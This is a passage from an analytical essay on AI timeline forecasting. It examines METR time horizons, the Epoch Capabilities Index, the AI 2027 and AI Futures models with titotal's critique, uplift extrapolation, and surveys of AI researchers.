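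The target is the least scientific part of the calculation. A month is a popular choice because few jobs seem to need longer stretches of unsupervised work. Lewis notes that the AI Futures Project has used targets between about three and 125 years for the 80% horizon. The highest is about 40 times the lowest, which shifts the date by 19 months at the faster rate and by more than three years at the slower. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group's forecasters acknowledge that they don't know which time horizon corresponds to their Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

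They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. A tool that gives no help has an uplift of 1, so they estimate the doubling time of uplift minus one and extend that trend to the level they expect of an Automated Coder. This is closer to what they want to forecast, but they still have to decide how much uplift amounts to automation, and they can't get that from the trend line. A forecaster could predict exactly when horizons will pass 167 hours and still be wrong by years about when companies will stop needing programmers.

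No one has measured how hard month-long tasks are for AI. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its old tasks, and the harder tasks have extended the measured range only to 27 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. If difficulty barely rises around 100 hours, as they found between 2 and 30 minutes, models would reach month-long tasks sooner than the formula predicts, but if it rises steeply there, they would take longer.

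### Why horizons grow, and whether they can keep growing

Extending a trend is safer when someone can explain it. Toby Ord has proposed a simple model in which a long task is a chain of steps, and failing any step means failing the task. If an AI fails each step with probability P, it completes n steps with probability (1 − P)ⁿ. With a 2% failure rate per step, it has an even chance of completing 34 steps, and with a 1% rate, 69. Halving the failure rate roughly doubles the horizon, even when that means raising reliability only from 98% to 99% per step. Horizons therefore grow exponentially if the failure rate falls by the same fraction each year.

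The model is too simple. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but in METR's fitted curves it is between a quarter and a sixth as long. It also implies that an AI model should sometimes pass and sometimes fail any task near its horizon. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. When an AI model attempted a task several times, every attempt had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Much of what looks like random failure is therefore an AI model's inability to do particular tasks, and horizons grow as companies reduce the number of tasks their models can't do.

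Companies do this with more computing power, data and practice, all of which cost money. Computing power for training grew threefold to fourfold a year while horizons doubled every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. The similar rates suggest a link, but any two quantities that grow steadily will move together, even if neither affects the other.

In early 2026 some forecasters used these inputs to argue that the computing power used for reinforcement learning could not keep growing tenfold a year. They attributed the extra speed since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which companies had expanded from a small share of their training budgets. If reinforcement learning takes a tenth of the computing power for training and grows tenfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, it would fill the entire budget after 20 months and could then grow only as fast as the total. Spending is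 also a limit, because a few more years of the same growth would cost trillions of dollars. The forecasters expected the doubling time to drift back to seven months in 2026 or 2027.

By November 2026 this hadn't happened. Growth in computing power did slow, but too early to fit the argument. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Horizons grew faster over the same period, so the supply of chips can't be the main reason for the speed-up. Part of the difference comes from how well the chips run. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

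AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR investigated this at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably caused more than half of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. This is a serious problem for the slowdown argument, which counts the inputs that companies buy but not the research help that grows as models improve. But outsiders can't check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

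The chart can't show whether a ceiling is near. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve, which flattens out, because the early part of the curve looks just like an exponential, and tiny differences in the data would enormously change the estimated ceiling. But a slowdown would not necessarily change the nearer dates much. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months for one more year and every seven months after that, they still reach a working month in September 2027. They reach a working year in July 2029, nine or ten months later than if the faster rate continued.

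### What to put on the vertical axis

All these dates assume that the logarithm of the time horizon keeps rising in a straight line. The same models' progress looks different on other scales. On an ordinary axis marked in hours, the line curves steeply upwards. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from about 50 benchmarks, progress looks steady, except that it sped up once, in 2024.

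The ECI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. Epoch would therefore put a model that scores 88% three units above one that scores 27%. On a benchmark with a large α, scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a benchmark can only distinguish models within that range.

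*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses an S-curve because scores should rise roughly in line with capability, except near 0% and 100%, where a benchmark is too hard or too easy to show differences. The S-curve joins these parts smoothly, but a straight line cut off at both ends fits the data almost equally well.

Epoch observes only the scores, and finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all of them. Most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks, but the overlaps make them comparable, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met. GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, has an ECI of 142. It scores 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of contest mathematics problems, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI. Epoch uses results like these to estimate the difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks, so it can compare a weak model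 tested only on the first with a strong one tested only on the second.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Adding ten to every C and every D leaves each predicted score unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every α. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium) at 150. Under an earlier convention, GPT-5's figure was 2.7. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, and although that is 16% higher than GPT-5's 150, the percentage is not a useful measure of how much more capable it is.

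METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the model's horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the task's human time in place of D. Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends mostly on the choice of units. If models gain one unit of C every few months, their progress is a straight line on the ECI. If each unit of C corresponds to one doubling of the horizon, the same progress is an exponential curve in hours. Lewis finds that each doubling goes with a rise of about six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks passed, so even a plain count of passes rises in a nearly straight line. Nguyen and Fithian estimated an ability score for each model, rescaled it, and got almost exactly METR's chart with its logarithmic axis.

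### Lewis's case against every scale

Lewis argues that nobody has a scale on which equal steps stand for equal gains in ability. On a thermometer, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30, but marks on a maths test don't work that way. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be silly to call them 50% better. That would be justified only if the marks measured skill at answering such questions in equal steps, and if that skill were practically the same thing as being good at maths.

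Time horizons pass the first of these tests more easily than most measures, since an hour is a real unit. But they give strange results as a measure of capability. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes to the 50% horizon, more than the 293 minutes that all earlier progress in computing had produced. Any exponential curve has this property, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it. Lewis suspects that the exponential comes from how long people take to do the tasks. A problem slightly too hard for someone can take them many times longer, as when a person without the training attempts a doctoral exam question, and METR's outside contractors were far slower than its own engineers on the same problems. If time rises exponentially with difficulty, then exponential growth in horizons is roughly linear growth in ability. Lewis admits that one could equally well treat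 time as the true measure and say that ability itself grows exponentially, and no measurement shows which view is right.

Switching to the ECI doesn't help, because the spacing of its units depends on an assumed S-curve, and a different curve could fit the scores as well and space the models differently. Chess-style ratings do have equal units, in that a given gap always means the same odds of winning, but those odds don't measure how much more capable the winner is. A model that beats another at programming contests a thousand times for every loss isn't a thousand times better at programming.

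Epoch AI describes the index more confidently. Its guide says that a single score means nothing on its own, but that the scale is linear, so a ten-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on it. In the index's founding paper, however, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had been less impressed by it. The paper suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the step seem less impressive, or that limited data had distorted the early scores. Lewis sees no reason to have expected the units to match anyone's impressions.

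Epoch doesn't seem to have replied to Lewis. In November 2026 it adopted a Bayesian method, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Epoch can now say, for example, that GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. This improves the ranking of models, but the spacing between them is as doubtful as before. Small differences between scores near the top of a benchmark also still imply large differences in capability. With α at 1, a score of 99% is 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% is 6.9 units above it. On an S-curve a perfect score would imply infinite capability, so Epoch has to replace it with a lower one. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that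 the choice of replacement affects the results.

Lewis's argument doesn't affect rankings, because stretching or squeezing a scale never changes the order of the models on it. Nor does it affect the dates on which models first passed particular tasks or reached a given benchmark score. But it invalidates claims that one model is "twice as capable" as another, and it casts doubt on the claim that "AI progress has doubled in speed." One of the findings behind METR's assessment of Anthropic is that the company's models have gained ECI points about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. This means their capabilities have grown about twice as fast only if a point near 170 represents the same gain in capability as a point near 140.

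The apparent acceleration of 2024 may also come from a change in the tests, even though it appears in both the ECI and the time horizons. Benchmark designers began to release many more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at about the time companies began to train models for those skills. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so the same gain in ability could produce a bigger jump in scores. METR's task set also changes, from one-step tasks of a few seconds to the longer HCAST tasks, and the trend steepens near that change. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, since the models may really have begun to improve faster at that time. Either way, a forecaster who wants a date for longer tasks of the HCAST kind should still use the recent rate, because those tasks fall on the same side of the change as the recent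 trend.

A forecast date depends on the assumption that the trend will stay straight on a logarithmic axis. Suppose the horizon has just doubled from 13.5 hours to 27 in 3.6 months. If it keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach 167 hours in another 9.5 months. If it follows a straight line on an axis of plain hours instead, adding 13.5 hours every 3.6 months, it will take 37 months. METR tested this on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which rises faster than any exponential. That is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic axis for the next few doublings, but a weaker one for all six doublings between 27 hours and a working year.

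## Simulation models and written scenarios

A trend will change if AI starts to do much of the research that improves AI, or if companies run short of chips. A trend line doesn't include these causes, so a forecaster using one can only guess the size of the change. A simulation model is meant to calculate that change from its causes.

### How a model turns assumptions into dates

Thomas Kwa built one of the smallest such models in about 15 hours, and METR published it in February 2026. It has eight parameters, and two equations do most of the work:

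growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, or how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. C is the computing power, and L is the number of human researchers. The product C × S is "effective compute", so doubling efficiency counts the same as doubling computing power. f is the fraction of AI research that AI can do. It follows the same S-shaped curve σ as the ECI, reaching one half when effective compute equals E, and v controls how steeply it rises.

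The two equations form a loop. As software improves, f rises and people have fewer tasks left to do. When AI can do half the tasks, there are twice as many people for each remaining one, and when it can do 99%, there are 100 times as many. This speeds up research, which improves the software and raises f again. Two exponents slow this loop. The exponent α is well below one because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so extra labour helps less and less. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out.

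Kwa doesn't know the right values for the parameters, so each one gets a range. For example, AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026, and β lies between 0.3 and 1. The computer draws one value from each range, runs the equations forward and records when f passes 99%. It repeats this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, and the recorded dates make up the timeline. Half of Kwa's runs reach 99% by some point in 2032.

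The spread of dates reflects Kwa's uncertainty about the inputs, which are "basically educated guesses" according to the note. It doesn't include uncertainty about the equations. To find out which inputs matter, Kwa fixed one at a time and let the others vary. The slowness of automation and β had the largest effects, but neither easily pushed the median past 2036. Even a β of 0.9 gave a median of 2034. Kwa thinks it is probably impossible to test the model by starting it in an earlier year and comparing its output with what happened. AI did very little AI research before 2025, so there is almost no history of the loop to test against.

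Effective compute was already the main quantity in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, projected when that much would be available, and got a median of 2050. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI on its own development, which brought the median forward by ten years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Both forecasters did well on spending and the price of computing. But they assumed that software efficiency would grow by 30% a year, and it actually grew by about 200%, according to a passage from the same retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Over a decade, software efficiency would grow 14-fold at the assumed rate and 59,000-fold at the actual one. Cotra had taken the 30% figure mainly from one paper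 about one task.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might become superintelligent within about three years. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each following period until they reached an ending, and then discarded the draft and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending. Writing this way forces authors to work out how each event leads to the next, and it produces predictions that readers can check. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely, and the story doesn't include an estimate of its probability.

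The group used a separate timeline model to estimate probabilities. It forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. In the story this happens in March 2027, which is earlier than the median of either version of the model. With Lifland's parameters, those medians were August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030.

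The simpler version extended METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes, doubling it around every 4.5 months, until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought the horizon would need to reach ten years, while a colleague thought six weeks would be enough. The model gave 45% weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Ten per cent sounds minor. But if the first doubling takes a time T, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and *n* doublings take

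T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total time stays below 10T for any *n*, so infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

| Doublings | Growth in the horizon | Time if every doubling takes 4 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 40 months | 26 months |
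| 20 | 1 million-fold | 80 months | 35 months |
| 40 | 1 trillion-fold | 160 months | 39 months |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 40 months |

The formula also makes the forecast date depend very little on the choice of target. Starting from 15 minutes, a six-week horizon is ten doublings away, and a ten-year horizon, which is 80 times as long, is a little over 16 doublings away. If every doubling took 4.5 months, Lifland's and the colleague's forecasts would differ by 28 months. Because the formula makes each doubling shorter than the last, they differ by less than eight months.

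### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* by titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. It examines the code as well as the text and shows that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time, so the present horizon makes no difference to it. The model nevertheless used exactly 10% in every run, with no range around it and no explanation for the choice. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035. The formula also breaks down after the date when the horizon becomes infinite, and for 2030 it gives a complex number for the horizon.

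titotal then ran the model backwards, to see whether it matched the years before 2025. It fitted poorly. The model also sped up progress to allow for AI's help with research, and running this part backwards implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the model's own makers had put AI's help in those years at between 3% and 30%. Because this speed-up applied to every run, even the runs labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially. The ones labelled "superexponential" bent upwards twice, and their median curve didn't match METR's measurements.

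The code also differed from the group's write-up. The more complex version began with the date at which AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. The curve gave an 80% chance of a date between early 2026 and early 2027, while Lifland had entered September 2025 to January 2031. A graph that the group shared widely didn't come from the model either. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%.

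AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts much of this criticism. The poor fit to the past was largely due to a bug. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up research by a factor of 1.1, and that a superhuman coder would speed it up by 8.5. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of the two factors, 3.06. Lifland had meant to subtract one from each factor, take the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, and add the one back, which gives 1.87. Correcting this alone moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder nine months later. The group then corrected all the errors that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and made a few small fixes of its own. Together, these changes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about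 30%.

The group calls this normal for a young field and paid each critic $500. But the median moved by more than two years without anyone learning anything new about AI, and the published distribution gave readers no indication that this kind of error was possible. After the group fixed the bug, the faster-than-exponential curve fitted past horizons well. The group attributes much of this fit to luck, since nobody had run the model backwards before publication.

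The group pointed out that the write-up did list the RE-Bench dates, and titotal withdrew the claim that it hadn't. The group agreed that the text was unclear and apologised for the graph. It also argued that the graph had understated its case. The model's central run had shorter horizons in 2025 than the graph's curve, so new AI models would have looked further ahead of schedule if compared with that run.

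The group still defends faster-than-exponential growth, and now thinks it should have had more than 45% of the weight. The main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by METR's definition, because no human task would be long enough to bring its success rate below the chosen level. If companies ever build such an AI, the horizon must go from finite to infinite in a finite time, which no exponential curve can do. Kwa and colleagues made the same point in METR's original paper.

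This is a good argument that the curve eventually bends upwards, at least if one accepts that such an AI would also beat people at thousand-year tasks. But it doesn't establish when the bend begins, because the horizon could grow exponentially for another decade and bend upwards only at the end.

For the timing, the group argues that long projects mostly test planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one project to the next. Going from a 1,000-year horizon to a 2,000-year one should therefore take less progress than going from one minute to two. From personal experience of coding, Lifland expects the effect to become substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. titotal has the opposite intuition, because an amateur can get through a week-long job by following tutorials, while a year-long job needs someone with years of experience,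 and an AI has far fewer examples of year-long jobs to learn from. METR's measurements stop at 27 hours, just short of the range where the two sides disagree.

The AI Futures Project also responds to the nanosecond experiment, arguing that if horizons were that short today, they would presumably be doubling more slowly too, so one should shift the whole curve to the right and not just lower its starting point. That is a fair account of how to use the formula, but it makes the present doubling time even more important, and METR's estimates of it have ranged from 3.6 to seven months.

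titotal ended by drawing six curves through METR's data, each with a plausible story behind it. They gave dates for a superhuman coder from within a year to never. The group liked this part and said it would have been at home on its own blog. What remains is a disagreement about what such models are for. titotal objects to people basing life decisions on them and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that someone choosing whether to go to law school is betting on a timeline either way, and that a flawed model is better than intuition alone. Lifland is right that nobody can avoid the bet. But a flawed model helps only if its user discounts it for errors like these, and Lifland did so at the time, with a personal median later than either version's.

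### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced its model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the future into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder. For this stage, the model still relies on METR's time horizons, but it allows the growth of computing power and staff to slow down and AI to speed up research. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. Getting there takes "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help.

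Whether the third stage becomes an explosion depends on whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With median parameters and no growth in computing power, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of runs, each doubling takes less time than the last.

The new model put the superhuman coder three to five years later than the old one. The group broke down the five-year version of the gap:

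| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year |
| New parameter values | About 1 year |

METR's 80% horizons grew more slowly than the group had expected, which accounts for 0.6 of the last year. This is the only part of the five years that the breakdown attributes to a new measurement. Most of the rest came from changing the equations, partly because the old ones had not properly accounted for improvements getting harder to find.

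The model still includes faster-than-exponential growth, now through a parameter with a range of values. This "doubling difficulty growth factor", *d*, is the effort needed for one doubling of the horizon divided by the effort needed for the previous one, with effort measured in growth of effective compute. In *AI 2027*'s model it was 0.9, and Lifland's median is now 0.92. When *d* is below 1, infinitely many doublings take 1 / (1 − *d*) times the effort of the first, which is 10 times at 0.9, 12.5 times at 0.92 and 20 times at 0.95. At 1, growth is exponential and the horizon never becomes infinite. Changing *d* alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to about 2050. Raising it from Kokotajlo's preferred value to 1 delays the date by five years, to 2034.

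Lifland's intuitions implied a *d* of about 0.93 for the step from hours to weeks and 0.7 for the step from weeks to years. But 0.7 fits past horizons badly, so the group kept a single value between the two. The group acknowledges that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are guesses.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved the median forecast for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, in large part because of new data. METR had released harder tasks and measured several new AI models, which led Kokotajlo to shorten the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one year because, according to AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months at a constant doubling time of four months. Up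 to a third of the change in the forecast may therefore have come from Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Extrapolating uplift

In August 2026 the group published a simple version of its uplift method, with three inputs. Kokotajlo set present uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19:

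log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counted from mid-August 2026, this gives a date of May 2028. If present uplift is instead 1.2, the top of the range in METR's trial, uplift minus one starts at 0.2 and has to grow 95-fold. That takes 6.6 doublings, or 33 months, which moves the date to May 2029. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | Months needed | Automated Coder |
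|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.04x (bottom of METR's range) | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Present uplift 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4x (Anthropic's staff survey) | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The dates run from autumn 2027 to spring 2030, a much narrower range than *d* produced in the older method. The widest differences come from the present uplift, which researchers can at least measure now.

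The doubling time has weaker support. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey followed the release of an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt it was longer. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they overestimate uplift minus one by the same factor each time, the doubling time is unaffected, but if that factor grows with their enthusiasm, the estimated doubling time will be too short.

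The full model can use uplift, time horizons or company revenue to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The revenue method relies on the leading company's revenue having grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and on a guess at that company's revenue when it has an Automated Coder. With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weak evidence because the methods share the rest of the model, and the same person guessed what level of uplift, time horizon or revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. The group tried to choose parameters without looking at the results, although Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output. It concedes that its members may have unconsciously confirmed what they already believed.

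Lifland and colleagues published these final forecasts for the Automated Coder, after each author had adjusted the model's output:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters share a model and have read the same evidence, so their forecasts differ because of judgement. They nearly agree on the earliest plausible dates, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Lifland moved the model's dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had done the same with the *AI 2027* model and was glad he had. Kokotajlo moved the dates one month earlier because events seemed to be following the *AI 2027* story at about 75% of its speed.

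### The revision of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised these forecasts less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. On 10 November, they said they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

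METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced the forecasters more than any other source. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the company's twofold acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, there was less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November.

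For all progress to go 1.7 times as fast, the staff's work must speed up by much more than 1.7-fold, because progress also depends on computing power. In Kwa's equations, if α is 0.3, towards the top of Kwa's range, research goes 1.7 times as fast only when there is nearly six times as much labour for each remaining task. That means AI can do 83% of the work, whereas Kwa had assumed 25% to 50% for January.

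The forecasters tried several simple models as well as their own:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
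| Tom Davidson's toy model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The simple models' forecasts range from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these models leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their forecasts could be too late. Relying on self-reported uplift could make the forecasts too early.

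The forecasters got the earliest date by filtering runs of the AI Futures Model. They left the model unchanged, discarded every run in which AI's contribution in November 2026 didn't match 1.7, and took the median of the rest. This is a sound way to use new evidence if the model is right, since events with a 4% chance do happen. But the remaining runs use combinations of parameters that the forecasters had considered unlikely, and filtering can't correct errors in the equations. When they also required AI's contribution in May 2026 to have been 1.2, the date moved later. They suspect that the model is wrong somewhere, but a preliminary search for the error reached no strong conclusions.

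The observation behind the revision also rests partly on judgement, because both the doubling of speed and AI's share of it are estimates. METR's range for the overall acceleration started at 1.3-fold. If AI was responsible for 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.2-fold. Kwa's equations give the same figure when AI can do half the work and α is 0.3, so at the low end of METR's range there would have been little discrepancy to explain.

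Other forecasters also changed their minds that month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year, though many people remain sceptical. To the extent that these new forecasts were responses to the same METR report, they don't independently support the AI Futures Project's revision.

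## Surveys of experts, forecasters and the public

The AI Futures Project's dates rest on the judgement of three people who work together. Surveys collect the judgements of hundreds or thousands of people, so one person's quirks affect the result less. But the organisers decide whom to invite, how to word the questions and how to combine the answers, and the wording alone can move the forecast date by more than a decade.

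### From an invitation list to a date

The dates of 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every job come from the largest survey of AI researchers so far. Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

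The respondents all replied in October 2023, when they were judging by models such as GPT-4, whose time horizon was a few minutes. The journal version of the paper came out in October 2025, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described the survey as the most recent large one of experts. But the dates they forecast reflect what researchers believed three years ago, so quoting them as current expert opinion would be misleading.

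Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, the results could be skewed if people with strong views about AI's future were more likely to answer. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague for this reason and offered everyone $50. They looked for signs of bias and found none large enough to change the results much. The mix of respondents still matters, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest.

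Many respondents were not used to thinking in probabilities. In 196 cases, someone gave a milestone a lower chance of arriving within a longer period than within a shorter one. This is impossible, so Grace and colleagues deleted those answers. When people wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, the researchers entered 100 million years.

Grace and colleagues then averaged the individual curves, which gives confident people a lot of influence. Suppose five researchers estimate the chance that a milestone will arrive by 2040. Two are certain that it will, and three give it a 10% chance. The average is 46%, while the middle respondent's answer is 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, usually reports the middle respondent's answer. The panel's median of 2050 for AGI is therefore not directly comparable with the researchers' 2047, which comes from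 an averaged curve and refers to a different milestone.

Karger and colleagues combined the forecasts of the economists they surveyed in two ways. For annual growth in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, the median of the economists' 10th percentiles was 1% and the median of their 90th percentiles was 7%. When the researchers averaged the economists' full probability distributions instead, the upper end rose to 8.4%. The averaged distribution is wider because it includes the economists' disagreement with one another as well as each economist's own uncertainty.

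### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues tested whether the wording of their survey questions affected the answers. They gave half the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. They gave the other half three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence) and asked how likely the milestone was within each. A respondent with a settled view would give answers that fit the same probability curve under either wording.

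The people who named years gave even odds by 2040, after 17 years, while those who named probabilities gave even odds by 2057, after 34 years. The published date of 2047 gives both groups equal weight. Perhaps a list of 10, 20 and 40 years suggests to people that the answer lies in that range. Grace and colleagues don't know which version of the question gives more accurate answers.

The 17-year gap is larger than the change that drew the most attention, which brought the forecast 13 years closer than the 2022 edition's date of 2060. Still, AI researchers did change their minds during the year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Both editions used both wordings, and even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 37 years of 2022. The organisers had also added four publication venues, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone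 else. Comparing answers to the same question over time is therefore safer than relying on any one date.

The long gap between the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all jobs also predates the 2023 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) describes the first edition, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. They gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061 and of full automation of labour by 2138. The gap has exceeded 60 years in all three editions, so an unusual sample in one year can't be the cause.

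Wording can matter far more than this when the probabilities are small. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's format. The estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of some rare events as examples. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so they may be less affected.

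### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

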